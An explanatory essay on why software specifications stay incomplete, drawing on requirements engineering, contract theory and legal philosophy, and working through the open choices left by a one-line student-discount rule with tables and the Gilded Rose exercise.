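# Why software specifications stay incomplete, and whether AI agents can infer what was left out

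## What is a specification, and what can be missing from it?

A software specification is a written description of how a program should behave. The requester wants the software and gives the instruction, and the implementer turns it into a working program. Requesters include companies, government departments and people with an idea for a website. Until recently, implementers were always programmers, but now they are often AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that write, run and correct code from an instruction in plain English.

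*Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (Jureta, 2015) mentions specifications as simple as bare to-do lists and as formal as descriptions written for a program to check mechanically. A specification can also be a single sentence. Suppose the owner of an online shop sends this to whoever maintains the checkout: "Students get 20% off orders over £100." The sentence seems complete, but the checkout has to charge a definite amount for every order, including kinds of order the owner never considered. Wherever the sentence doesn't settle the amount, there is an open choice, a decision about behaviour that the implementer must make because the specification doesn't settle it. Whether the implementer is a programmer or an AI agent, we can ask who really makes such decisions and whether they can match what the requester would have wanted.

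### Facts about the world

The best-known account of what a specification has to achieve is "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), by the software engineers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Requirements engineering is the work of finding out what a system must do before anyone builds it. Zave and Jackson begin by observing that people who request a system want something to be true outside the computer, in what they call the environment. In *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, her summary of the work, Zave calls the environment "the only thing" that matters for requirements.

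A requirement is something that must be true in the world once the software is in use. For example, a lift must come when somebody presses the button, or no two people may hold tickets for the same theatre seat. A specification describes the machine's behaviour only at its boundary with the world, through events that belong to both, such as a keypress or a sensor signal. Connecting the two takes facts about the world that are true whatever the machine does.

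Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses a lift as an example. The car must stop at the floor the passenger wants. The controlling computer cannot observe the car's position directly, but it can switch the motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. The sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor is switched off. So a program that switches off the motor as soon as the sensor comes on leaves the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough.

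Zave and Jackson write the general relation as

K, S ⊢ R

where K is the set of facts about the world, S the specification and R the requirement. The sign ⊢ means that one can prove what stands on its right from what stands on its left, with no further knowledge of the world. Take the 8-inch fact out of K and the proof fails, although not a line of the program has changed. If the brake wears and the car coasts for 12 inches, it stops nearly four inches above the floor, and the computer has still done exactly what the specification describes.

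The student rule can fail in the same way. Suppose the owner wants students to pay 20% less on orders over £100 and everybody else to pay in full. The checkout receives an email address, a basket and a card number, but no direct evidence that the customer is a student. The implementer might therefore decide to charge 80% of the price if the account has a confirmed university email address and the goods come to more than £100, and the full price otherwise. This does what the owner wants only if every student, and nobody else, has a university email address. Given that assumption, the proof is short, but nobody wrote the assumption down, and it is false. Lecturers also have university addresses and would get the discount, while a student at a small college may have none and would pay full price, even though every test based on the specification passes.

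The owner's sentence is not a specification by the standards of Jackson and Zave's *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995), which sets three conditions. A specification mentions only events and states that the machine shares with the world, it constrains only what the machine controls, and it does not depend on the future. The word "students" breaks the first condition. (A discount on the goods a customer ends up keeping would break the third, since nobody knows at the checkout what will be returned.) The owner sent a requirement, and the implementer translated it into a specification, including the part about email addresses. Programmers use the word "specification" more loosely, for whatever written description they build from, and the student rule is a specification in that sense.

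The rule's wording can also mislead. Jackson insists on keeping wishes apart from facts, but "students *get* 20% off" is a wish phrased as a fact. Someone reading it quickly may not notice that nothing yet makes it true.

Jureta quotes in full Zave and Jackson's criteria for when the work of specifying is complete. Somebody has checked that each statement in K is true of the environment. The customer has accepted each requirement and confirmed that R as a whole expresses all of their desires for the project. S stays within its proper bounds, one proof shows that K and S together imply R, and another shows that K and S do not contradict each other. A shop adding a student discount will not do all this, but the criteria still help locate failures that have nothing to do with bad programming. A fact about the world may be missing or wrong, or one of the customer's wishes may be missing from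 R. It is hard to be sure that R expresses "all" of the customer's desires, because people can only confirm the wishes that come to mind.

Some requirements cannot be met by software alone. Jackson imagines a lift customer who wants a passenger's request cancelled if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot distinguish between passengers, so the customer would need different equipment as well as software. A shop owner who wants the discount to cover only what students buy for themselves has much the same problem.

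Researchers now apply the formula to systems that learn from data, where the facts in K are harder to list. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic braking system in a driving simulator, varying the pedestrians and the weather to find cases where the car failed to brake properly. The failures they found included cases involving children (who appear small to the detector), people crossing from left to right, and bad weather. The researchers distinguish three repairs, which also apply to the shop. The owner can change the specification and have the checkout ask for proof of enrolment. She can change the requirement and let lecturers have the discount too. Or she can write down the assumption and promise the discount only where it holds, to students at universities that issue addresses.

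### The programs a specification allows

Zave and Jackson's formula defines when a specification is good enough. To see what a specification leaves open, we can think of it as the set of all possible programs whose behaviour agrees with it. *Interface Specifications*, lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this with a function that looks for a number in a list. If the number occurs exactly once, the function must return its position. If the number is missing or occurs more than once, the function may return anything and still count as a valid implementation.

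A specification is complete for a case *x* when every program in its set does the same thing there, meaning P(*x*) = Q(*x*) for any two programs P and Q in the set. Adding a sentence to the specification can remove programs from the set but cannot add any.

The student rule is complete, on any ordinary reading, for an undergraduate buying £150 of goods with no delivery charge and no other offer. She pays £120. Read literally, the rule is incomplete for a plumber with the same basket. It contains nothing about people who aren't students, so a program that gives everyone 20% off also satisfies it. Hardly anyone would build that program, because readers know how shops write their offers and take "students" to mean "only students" without noticing that they have added the restriction.

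A specification can allow many programs even when each one always gives the same answer to the same input. *Designing Specs*, a chapter of MIT course notes, calls such specifications "underdetermined." Its example is another search function, which may return any position at which the number occurs. One implementer searches from the front of the list and another from the back. Both programs satisfy the specification, but they give different answers when the number occurs twice. Implementers nearly always make such choices while writing the code, so by the time a student reaches the checkout, somebody has already decided everything about her price, deliberately or not.

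Much of this room is harmless, and requesters are glad to leave it. The shop's owner wants her orders listed by date and does not care which sorting method the programmer picks. A specification can also be loose for the benefit of the system's users. In 1995, Jackson and Zave gave the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The customer insists that entries never exceed payments, but otherwise lets people pay and enter in any order, because strictly alternating coins and entries would be a nuisance to teachers with a party of children. An implementer who tightened the rule to require an entry after each coin would have made the turnstile worse.

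Deliberate freedom and a harmful gap look the same in a specification, because both are omissions. The requirement distinguishes them. If every program that satisfies the specification would give the requester what she wants, given the facts about the world, the choice is free. If only some would, there is a gap, and she depends on the implementer to choose one of those. A proof of K, S ⊢ R would rule out such gaps, because it covers every program that satisfies S, but only as far as R itself is complete.

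A detail that a specification safely leaves open can become a gap when circumstances change. If two orders have the same date, the owner doesn't care which comes first in her list. But if the warehouse starts packing from the top of the list and stock runs short, the sorting method determines which customer goes without.

### Omission, ambiguity, vagueness and contradiction

Specifications fail to settle cases for different reasons, which need different remedies. Bertrand Meyer has a longer classification of defects, but four kinds are enough to cover the problems with the student rule.

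Wording is ambiguous when it has two or more definite readings, each satisfied by a different set of programs. Suppose a student puts £95 of goods in her basket and delivery costs £6. She gets the discount if "order" means the whole bill, but not if it means only the goods. Once somebody asks, the owner can resolve the ambiguity by saying which meaning is intended.

"Student" poses a different problem because the word is vague, meaning that it has borderline cases. A second-year undergraduate is clearly a student, but people who know all the facts and speak perfect English may still hesitate over an apprentice who spends one day a week at college, or a pensioner on a ten-week evening course in Spanish. No alternative reading of the word would remove these cases. Somebody has to draw a line, and the people just outside it will have a fair complaint wherever it falls.

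A contradiction needs a second statement. Suppose the shop's general terms include the line "No customer receives more than 10% off." For a student's £150 order, the discount rule sets the price at £120, while the general terms forbid anything below £135. No program can satisfy both, so the set of acceptable programs is empty. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so, as Jureta points out, an inconsistent specification would "prove" every requirement. This is why Zave and Jackson demand a separate proof of consistency. In practice the programmer builds something anyway and quietly violates one of the two statements.

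An omission is a case that the specification does not cover. Suppose a student buys goods priced at £120, pays £96 after the discount, and returns an item priced at £40. The £80 of goods she keeps would not have qualified for the discount. The shop could refund £32, which is what she paid for the item, or £16, so that she pays full price for what she keeps. A programmer who forgot about the discount would refund £40. Nothing in the owner's sentence favours any of these refunds, and it leaves out other matters besides returns.

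Jackson argues that such troubles arise because computers are built to behave like formal systems and the world is not. Words such as "sale" and "payment" mean different things to different speakers. Even when people agree on a meaning, in many cases it will be hard to decide whether the word applies. Any general statement about the world may also have an unlimited number of exceptions and special cases. Careful drafting can do a lot to clarify a word with two meanings, but it is much less clear how it could deal with unlimited exceptions.

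Omissions are also harder to notice than ambiguities. Two colleagues who read the word "order" differently may find out when they compare notes, and software can make a similar comparison. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a tool, tried on 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, that has a language model translate a requirement into formal logic repeatedly, with the model's randomness turned up so that different readings produce different formulas. Formulas produced this way from the student rule may well differ on delivery charges, but they are unlikely to differ on returns, because the rule doesn't mention them. To find that omission, a reviewer has to know enough about shops to think of returns unprompted.

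The sentence also doesn't look as if it needs to be searched for gaps. *HiddenLens* (2026) says such gaps survive reviews because the requirement appears complete and well written. The paper is about vague words, which a suspicious reviewer can at least underline, whereas an omission leaves nothing to mark. The shop's owner may first learn of the omission when a student returns a coat and questions the refund. By then the program has already produced an amount, and the programmer who decided how to calculate it may not remember making a choice.

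## Why can requesters not state everything in advance?

The shop's owner knew about returns because she deals with them every week, yet she left them out of her sentence about students. A more careful owner might have added a line about refunds. But requesters also leave out things they could not have included, however careful they were.

### What requesters know and do not say

People who describe a job they know well leave out most of what they know. This is usually sensible, since a reader who shares the knowledge doesn't need it spelled out. The owner did not write that students have to pay before the shop sends the goods. Requirements engineers call knowledge tacit when a customer has it but does not pass it on to the person working out what the software should do. Tacit knowledge causes trouble when the requester wrongly believes that the implementer shares it.

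*Unknown Knowns* (2011), a one-page conference paper, gives four reasons why customers don't share everything they know. Some withhold knowledge because they expect to gain by it. Others don't realise that what they know is worth mentioning. The owner may never think to tell a programmer that students buy coats in October and return a third of them. Customers may also try to share something but be unable to put it into words. The owner may recognise at a glance an order from a reseller posing as a student, but be unable to say how. Finally, customers may not be aware that they know something. If the owner has always rounded refunds up to the next pound, she may not know that she has a policy. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, quoted by Dreyer, Wynn and Bown (2020), thought that all personal knowledge was partly like this and called it "unspecifiable".

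*Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) examined how tacit knowledge comes out in conversation. The researchers simulated 34 interviews in which customers described software they wanted. The customers were seven software engineers and 11 specialists in fields such as agronomy and art history, and Ferrari played the analyst every time. The researchers used his notes and the recordings to extract 232 stretches of speech that he had found ambiguous.

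In their model, an analyst who hears a phrase must find a meaning for it and check that it fits everything he already believes about the project. If either step fails, he notices and can ask. For example, an art historian said he attributed paintings by the "connoisseurship method," a term Ferrari did not know. But if a wrong meaning fits, neither the analyst nor the customer has a reason to clarify it.

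Asking about an ambiguous phrase often led the customer to disclose tacit knowledge. Ferrari and colleagues do not present the interviews as a rigorous study, and their count leaves out any misunderstanding the analyst did not notice. Still, their finding suggests that an ambiguous phrase can be useful because it gives the analyst a reason to ask, which an omission does not.

More effort would uncover much of this knowledge. A programmer who spent a day at the returns desk would soon ask about refunds. Gacitua, Ma and colleagues write in *Making Tacit Requirements Explicit* that requirements engineers already have techniques for exposing tacit knowledge but do not always use them. Effort helps less when people cannot put what they know into words. Peter Naur (1985) points out in *Programming as Theory Building* that people recognise similarities between faces, tunes or the tastes of wines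 without criteria they could write down. He thinks programmers rely on similarities of this kind when they decide how a program should deal with the world. The owner could probably teach an assistant to spot resellers by working next to him for a month, but she could not write the programmer a rule for doing it.

### Learning by building

Requesters also cannot pass on knowledge that nobody has yet. William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued this in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982) against colleagues who wanted every specification finished before implementation began.

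One reason requesters can't state everything in advance is that the available technology may force a change to the specification. Suppose a specification calls for a stack, a store from which the program always takes the item it added last. A programmer can build a stack as a linked list, which grows with each new item, or as an array, a block of memory whose size he may have to fix beforehand. If he chooses the array, the stack can fill up, and the requester has to say what should happen when it does, even though she never asked for a limit.

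The other argument is that implementing a specification can reveal ways to improve it. For example, a programmer adding a search command to a text editor may find an existing pattern-matching routine that accepts wild cards, symbols that stand for any text. The requester can then have a better search than the one she described, and may well want it once she knows it is possible.

The student discount could change in both ways. The programmer might find that the shop's payment system accepts only one discount per order, so the owner has to decide which offer a student loses. Or he might find that the service he uses to confirm university addresses can tell lecturers from students, and the owner, who had not thought about lecturers, might decide to give them 10%.

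Swartout and Balzer's longer example is the controller for a package router, a machine that sorts parcels into bins. In the usual version, parcels slide down a branching chute and the controller sets a switch at each fork. The obvious specification, that every parcel reaches its own bin, can't always be met, because parcels slide at different speeds and one may follow another too closely for the switch to move between them. The second parcel then goes the wrong way whatever the program does. Somebody has to decide whether the machine should report the mistake, and whether a parcel that can no longer reach its bin should still affect the switches further down. Few people would think of that last question before working out how the switches operate.

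When people have solved a problem many times, a competent specification can cover difficulties such as arrays filling up and parcels bunching together, because experienced engineers know about them. For a new problem, the requester would have to foresee each design the implementer might choose and write down what she wanted under each. Feather (1984), in *Specification and Transformation*, described the experience of Swartout and Balzer's research group, which was developing a way to turn formal specifications into programs step by step with a computer's help. Even there, Feather expected that attempts at implementation would lead people to modify the specification, and he gave this as one reason why the process could not be fully automatic.

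A requester may learn as much from the finished product as from the design. Frederick Brooks, in *No Silver Bullet* (1987), argued that the hard part of building software is deciding what to build, and that better programming languages and tools only help with expressing that decision. He thought this was hard partly because software is invisible. A client who looks at an architect's floor plan can see that a bedroom has no door. Software has no shape in space, and diagrams of it become several overlapping networks, so the client cannot find an omission by looking.

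Brooks concluded that clients, even with an engineer's help, cannot specify a modern software product completely and correctly "before trying some versions of the product" (quoted in INNOQ's *The Mythical Man Month*, 2004). Many organisations wrote a specification, collected bids, and expected the winner to build and install a satisfactory system. Brooks called the assumption behind this procedure "fundamentally wrong" (quoted on the website of the consultancy SKMurphy).

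Brooks argued from experience and offered no measurements for this claim. The claim is also more convincing for a new kind of product than for a student discount, since many shops have run student discounts and the owner can read their terms. She would probably still learn something in the first month. She might find that students save up small purchases until they reach £100, and realise that she would rather have had the small orders. Naur treats this as normal, since people who use a program get ideas for other things it ought to do.

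Naur also held that the main product of programming is an understanding in the programmers' heads, which he called a theory, and that the code and documents are secondary. A programmer who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, justify why that part is the way it is, and see how best to change the program when somebody wants something new. Programmers form this understanding by doing the work, so a requester could not have included it in her instructions beforehand. Naur doubted that programmers could fully write it down afterwards either.

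His main evidence is the history of a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. It still proposed several major additions that ignored facilities already in the compiler, although the documents discussed those facilities at length. Group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Later programmers extended the compiler without group A's help, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible but no longer useful.

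This is one case without a comparison, and the knowledge had to pass between programmers rather than from a requester to a programmer. But group B was motivated, professional and well supplied with documents about an existing program, while a shop owner is trying to describe a program that doesn't exist yet.

Berry and Wing (1984) noticed that programmers had produced good software both by writing a specification first and by building a prototype first. They suggested that both methods work because somebody has already thought carefully through the problem once by the time of the real implementation. If they are right, a requester can learn some of what a prototype would teach by thinking harder before anyone builds anything. But nobody can observe how students react to the discount until it exists, so the owner needs a trial version and a few weeks of orders to find out.

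### The cost of completeness

Even when a requester can think of a case, writing it down may not be worth the effort. Economists have studied this problem in contracts. A contract is incomplete if it does not settle what the parties must do in some situation that may arise, and nearly all contracts are incomplete. Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for his work on contracts, argued that it therefore matters a great deal who has the right to decide in the cases a contract leaves out. In his theory, owning a machine or a building means having the right to decide how it is used in those cases.

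*Incomplete Contracts: Where Do We Stand?* (Tirole, 1999) discusses three common explanations for gaps in contracts. First, the parties cannot foresee everything that may happen. Second, describing every case they do foresee would cost too much. Third, a court may be unable to verify whether a given case has occurred, which makes it pointless to include. The student rule has all three problems. The third applies because the checkout cannot verify whether students are buying for themselves.

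The explanation from cost can be put as a rule. A clause is worth writing only if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the case arises, L is the loss if it arises and the clause is missing, and c is the cost of writing the clause. For a rule that applies to many orders, the left side has to be multiplied by the number of orders.

Suppose the shop refunds £32 for the returned £40 item when the owner would have preferred £16. The shop loses £16. If this happens in 1 of every 10,000 orders and the shop takes 50,000 orders a year, it loses £80 a year. If a programmer charges £200 to analyse the case and write the clause, the clause costs more than it saves on an offer that runs for one year. Over three years the loss would be £240, so the clause would be worth writing. The result also depends on L, the loss per fault. An equally rare fault that lost £1,000 each time would cost £5,000 a year.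 For a dialysis machine, where the loss may be a patient's life, a clause is worth writing even for very rare cases.

The cost c includes drafting the clause, programming it, testing it, explaining it to staff, and checking that it doesn't contradict the others. Naur makes the same point about flexibility, which means building in features that nobody needs yet so that the program can cope with future changes. Programmers have to design, test and describe each feature, and whether it is ever useful depends entirely on what happens later.

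A requester could fill some gaps with more effort, but leaves them because she judges that the effort would be wasted. She should reconsider if analysis becomes easier, because a lower c makes more clauses worth writing.

This sum can only include cases that somebody has thought of. To estimate p and L for returns, the owner must already have returns in mind. She leaves out unforeseen cases without ever judging whether they are likely or costly enough to matter. She can set aside money for a general search for them, perhaps based on how many surprises her last few offers produced, but she will not know when the search is finished.

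Unforeseen cases may matter less than this suggests. Tirole and Eric Maskin showed in 1999 that, under certain conditions, people who cannot describe future events in advance may do as well as people who can. They need to know how much the possible outcomes would be worth to them and agree on a procedure for describing events once they have happened. The owner might use a simple procedure of this kind by telling the programmer to bring her any question about money. She would not have to list the questions, but this works only if the programmer recognises one when it comes up.

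### General words and unforeseen cases

Even if the owner had unlimited time and money and defined every word in her sentence, she would still be writing in general terms about particular customers who haven't arrived yet. In "Verifiability," the philosopher Friedrich Waismann (1945) used the term "open texture" to mean that definitions of ordinary words never cover every possible case. His example was an animal that looked and behaved like a cat but then grew to a gigantic size. The word "cat" works well enough in daily life, but its meaning doesn't settle whether this animal is a cat.

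Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. The owner can resolve the vagueness of "student" in borderline cases she already knows about, such as the pensioner on the Spanish course, by stating who counts. Open texture is the possibility that a word with no unclear cases now will have some later. More exact rules can reduce vagueness, but they also consist of general words, which may be unclear in cases nobody foresaw.

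The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart thought such doubts were unavoidable because rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so have not decided what they want in every case.

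The word "order" could surprise the owner in the same way. Suppose customers start to shop through AI assistants, and one assistant combines the items a student and her two flatmates want into a single £110 basket and pays from the student's account. None of the three would have spent £100 alone, so it is unclear whether a student has placed an order over £100. If the owner wrote her sentence before such assistants existed, she neither forgot this case nor thought it too unlikely to mention.

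Software meets more of these cases when it succeeds. Brooks observed that once people find a program useful, they try it on problems at the edge of or beyond what its makers intended. The more students the discount attracts, the more of them will use it in ways the owner did not imagine.

Programs have this difficulty too, even though a computer needs a definite test. The programmer can replace "student" with "account with a confirmed university email address," and every account either passes or fails. But the owner wanted to reward students, and the email test is only a substitute for that aim. In an unforeseen case, the checkout still produces a definite price, but whether she wants that price is an open question. Feather accepted this about the formal language his own group had designed, writing that the gap between what people intend and a formal description of it "can only be narrowed,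 not eliminated."

An owner who spends an afternoon imagining unusual customers will write a better rule than one who doesn't. But she can only write rules for the customers she imagines, so spending more time would not remove the problem.

### Requesters who disagree

Unlike the single owner assumed so far, most software has several requesters, who may word requirements vaguely because exact wording would start an argument.

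Suppose the shop has grown, and the owner leaves the discount to her marketing manager and her finance manager. The marketing manager wants as many new customers as possible and would include the pensioner who is learning Spanish. The finance manager would limit the offer to full-time undergraduates. Both can sign a sentence that begins "Students get 20% off," and each may expect to win the argument about evening classes later, or hope that it never comes up. "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (Sunstein, 1995) describes something similar in constitutions. People can agree to protect equality or free speech while disagreeing about how to apply those principles in particular cases. Without the general wording, they might not have agreed on anything.

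Customers also have the most reason here to withhold knowledge on purpose, which is the first possibility in *Unknown Knowns*. If the marketing manager knows how many coats students return, she may withhold the number until the finance manager has approved the offer.

More analysis would not close this sort of gap, because the two managers have already thought about evening classes and want different things. If they wanted the same thing, they could write a definition in five minutes. They need to negotiate, or the owner has to overrule one of them. Either may be worth the trouble, but it can also end their agreement to offer a discount.

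The programmer sees only the word "students." If he asks what it means, the answer will depend on whether he asks the marketing manager or the finance manager. If he asks nobody and checks for a university email address, he will probably exclude the pensioner and unknowingly settle the dispute in the finance manager's favour.

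## How many choices does a one-line discount rule leave open?

The programmer settles one open choice when he decides to check for a university email address, but he must settle several more before the checkout can charge anyone. They are easiest to count if we ignore changes over time, so we'll assume for now that nobody graduates, nobody returns anything and the owner never edits her rule.

### The open choices

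The programmer has to decide who counts as a student. Even if the owner defines the word, the programmer must still decide whether the discount depends on the buyer or the recipient. A mother might order a desk on her own account for her son at university, and the son might order a kettle for his mother on his. If the checkout looks only at the account holder's status, it discounts the kettle but not the desk.

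He also has to decide whether an order of exactly £100 qualifies. "Over £100" literally excludes it, but people who write offers are not always so exact. The sample code for online shops in WooCommerce's *Apply a coupon for minimum cart total* shows customers a message offering a coupon if they spend "more than" 50, but it also applies the coupon at exactly 50. In the owner's shop, a student with exactly £100 of goods would pay £80 or £100 depending on this choice.

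Tax may or may not count towards the £100. British shops add 20% VAT to most goods, so goods priced at £90 before tax cost £108. WooCommerce compares a coupon's minimum spend with the subtotal the customer sees, which includes tax only if the shop displays prices with tax. A student could therefore get the discount at one shop but not at another that sells the same goods at the same final price, because the shops use different display settings.

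A £6 delivery charge can determine whether a £95 basket qualifies, as we have seen. Even if the basket qualifies without the charge, the programmer has to decide whether the 20% comes off delivery too. With £110 of goods and £6 for delivery, the student pays £94 if it doesn't and £92.80 if it does.

The 20% could also apply either to the whole order or only to the part above £100. Most people would say the whole order. But then the price drops suddenly at the threshold, and a student with exactly £100 of goods, who just misses the discount, pays as much as a student with £125 of goods. Income tax avoids such jumps by charging a higher rate only on income above a threshold. An owner who noticed the jump might say she had meant the discount to work the same way.

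### One basket, five prices

The programmer must also decide how the discount combines with other offers. Suppose a student with free delivery and a voucher for £15 off has £110 of goods in her basket.

| How the checkout applies the rule | Calculation | Student pays |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage first, then the voucher | £110 × 0.8 − £15 | £73 |
| Voucher first, with the threshold tested on the original £110 | (£110 − £15) × 0.8 | £76 |
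| Only the better of the two offers | £110 × 0.8 | £88 |
| 20% off the part above £100, then the voucher | £110 − £2 − £15 | £93 |
| Threshold tested after the voucher | £110 − £15 | £95 |

The programmer could defend any of these totals to the owner. If the voucher is a gift card that somebody paid for, it works like money and should come off last, which gives £73. If it is a promotion, the student is spending £95, and 20% off that gives £76. But £95 is not over £100, so the programmer can use the same reasoning to deny her the discount and charge the full £95. Many shops refuse to combine offers, which leads to £88. The £93 total requires the least natural reading of the sentence, but it avoids the sudden drop in price. The lowest and highest totals differ by £22, the full value of the discount.

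Companies that sell checkout software have had to choose among these answers. According to Shopify's help page *Combining discounts*, two discounts combine only if the shop has set both to allow it. Otherwise the checkout applies whichever is better for the customer, so our student would pay £88. If the shop allows the combination and both discounts apply to the whole order, the checkout takes off the percentage first and then the fixed amount, as in Shopify's *Discount combination examples*, so she would pay £73.

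Two percentage discounts can also combine in more than one way. For 10% and 20% off a $100 order, Shopify calculates both on the original $100 and charges $70. Commerce7's help page *How are discounts calculated when multiple promotions and coupons are applied* gives an example in which its software takes 20% off $100, then 10% off the remaining $80, and charges $72.

Shop owners do not always expect what the software does. In *Is there a way to make discounts depend on one another?*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, Tobe gave the example of a free shirt on orders over $100. Many shops wanted the $100 minimum to apply to the total after discounts on individual products, but Shopify gave discount apps the prices before those discounts. Tobe's team regularly received support requests from the resulting confusion.

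Developers can find the results puzzling too. In *Discount combinations*, another developer, bkspace, reported a fault in an offer that took 10% off an order, or 20% off if it was above $200. Adding a third plant took the basket past $200, and the checkout applied the 20% discount but not the discounts on individual products. With those discounts, the total would have been under $200 and only the 10% would have applied. A Shopify employee explained that the software had picked the combination that saved the customer more, and bkspace agreed that the behaviour felt correct.

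Even without a voucher, a student's total can depend on whether the software rounds each item's price or only the order total. Three items at £33.37 come to £100.11. Taking 20% off each item leaves £26.696, which rounds to £26.70, so three cost £80.10. Taking 20% off the whole order leaves £80.088, which rounds to £80.09. The difference is only a penny, but a receipt listing three items at £26.70 each and a total of £80.09 doesn't add up.

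### Putting the cases in a table

So far we have found open choices by thinking of awkward orders one at a time. A decision table makes the search more systematic. The programmer lists the conditions that might affect the result, writes a row for every combination of answers, and fills in each result using only what the specification settles. Any row left blank is an open choice.

Suppose he lists five yes/no conditions for the student rule: whether the customer is a student, whether the goods cost more than £100, whether there is a delivery charge, whether the customer has a voucher, and whether another offer covers anything in the basket. Each condition doubles the number of rows, so five conditions give 32 rows. He can shorten the table by writing a dash where the answer makes no difference.

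| Student? | Goods over £100? | Delivery charge? | Voucher? | Another offer? | Student discount | Rows covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | – | – | None | 16 |
| Yes | No | No | – | – | None | 4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | – | – | ? | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 20% off the goods | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | ? | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | – | ? | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | ? | 4 |

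Even if we take "students" to mean "only students" and apply the 20% to all the goods, the sentence leaves 11 of the 32 rows unsettled. It settles only one of the eight rows for students with more than £100 of goods, and that row is probably the order the owner had in mind when she wrote the sentence.

In *Decision Table Patterns*, Hillel Wayne calls a decision table complete if every combination of inputs has a row, and sound if no combination appears twice with different results. Some software checks both properties automatically. Red Hat's *Real-time verification and validation of guided decision tables* gives the example of a discount table with one row for students and another for people in the military. A customer who is both matches two rows, but this type of table allows only one match.

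The 32 rows are kinds of order. To count the different programs a programmer might write, we have to count his choices instead. Here are ten with two answers each:

- whether part-time students count
- whether a parent's order for a student counts
- whether exactly £100 qualifies
- whether tax counts towards the £100
- whether delivery counts towards the £100
- whether the 20% comes off the delivery charge
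- whether students can use vouchers as well
- whether the discount covers goods already on sale
- whether it covers gift cards, so that a student could buy £110 of credit for £88
- whether the checkout rounds each item or the total

The programmer can answer each of the ten questions either way, independently of the others, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible programs, and any two of them compute different prices for at least one order. The true number is larger, because some questions have more than two answers and the list could be longer. If somebody has thought of the ten questions, the owner needs to give only ten answers to get the program she wants, because each answer halves the number that remain.

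### The Gilded Rose

In *Modeling Missing Requirements*, Wayne tried decision tables on the Gilded Rose, a well-known programming exercise about an inn that sells goods. At the end of every day, a program updates each item's quality, a number from 0 to 50. Ordinary items lose quality, and they lose it twice as fast after their sell-by date. Aged brie gains quality as it gets older. Backstage passes gain quality faster and faster until the concert and are then worth nothing. One legendary item never changes. The programmer has to add "conjured" items, which lose quality twice as fast as ordinary ones.

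Wayne's first table combines the type of item with the number of days left, and a second table keeps the result between 0 and 50. Before he adds conjured items, the first table has nine rows, and the rules settle eight of them. The exception is brie past its sell-by date, because one rule makes brie improve with age and another makes overdue items lose quality twice as fast. Wayne finds several plausible answers:

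- It gains 1 a day, because the rule about brie overrides the rule about dates.
- It loses 2 a day, because the rule about dates overrides the rule about brie.
- It stays the same, because "twice as fast" really meant one point worse for every item.
- It gains 2 a day, because "twice as fast" applies to change in either direction.

The innkeeper might also want some special treatment for brie that the rules don't mention.

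The sentence about conjured items leaves more gaps. If any item can be conjured, the sentence adds nine rows, and Wayne can fill in only three of them. He cannot tell whether conjured brie improves or spoils, and he wonders whether a conjured ticket counts as counterfeit. Another blank row is for an ordinary conjured item past its sell-by date, which the inn might stock every week. Such an item loses 4 points a day if the penalties for being conjured and being past date multiply, or 3 if each takes off one extra point. Wayne finds 4 more reasonable but says the client has to decide, and he knows of a client who chose to add penalties instead.

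The exercise asks programmers to tidy up old code before they extend it, so Wayne thinks its author probably did not intend these gaps. He says the tables took him about as long to write as a paragraph of his article. A table therefore makes missing clauses quick to find, but somebody still has to settle each one.

### Conditions nobody listed

A decision table shows only missing combinations of the conditions in its columns. Wayne gives the example of a table with rows for red and blue. We can't tell whether it is complete until we know whether yellow is possible. Similarly, if the owner filled in all 11 blank rows of the student table, it would look complete but still have no rule for gift cards, because no column mentions them. If she thought of gift cards and added a column, the table would have 64 rows, some of them blank.

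Wayne found some of the Gilded Rose's other gaps by reading the rules rather than by building the table. The rules don't specify how much the program "lowers" an item's quality each day, whether an item can belong to two types at once, or whether the program should change the quality before or after it reduces the number of days left. He had to assume answers to some of these questions before he could write the rows. The student table also depends on an assumption, because its first column accepts only yes or no, and somebody has to choose one for the apprentice from the first section.

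Wayne also warns that tables work badly when an input is a list, because the number of rows grows too quickly. A shopping basket is a list of items, any of which might be a gift card, on sale or exempt from tax. The student table's single "another offer" column covers baskets that the shop may want to treat differently.

### Running code always decides

A running program does something for every order it receives, even where the specification leaves a row blank. Suppose the programmer writes the student rule in two steps. The program first multiplies the price by 0.8 if the account has a confirmed university address and the goods come to more than £100. It then subtracts any voucher. Although he has never thought about students with vouchers, our student with the £110 basket and £15 voucher pays £73. If he had put the voucher step first, she would have paid £76 or £95, depending on whether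 the program checks the £100 threshold against the total before or after the voucher. He may have chosen this order only because the voucher code was already at the end of the file.

A default is what a program does when nobody has chosen anything else. In this program, the word "otherwise" sets the default for every customer the programmer didn't consider. Software that runs decision tables directly also needs defaults. ServiceNow's *Modify decision table rules* explains how to fill in a "default result" for inputs that match no row. If the default row is empty, the software returns no default result. A checkout that looked up a discount in such a table and got no result would still have to do something, probably charge the full price.

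An error message is also an outcome, since the student can't buy her coat. The programmer could have the checkout hold unusual orders until the owner sets a price, which comes closest to leaving the choice open. But he can do this only for orders he has recognised as unusual.

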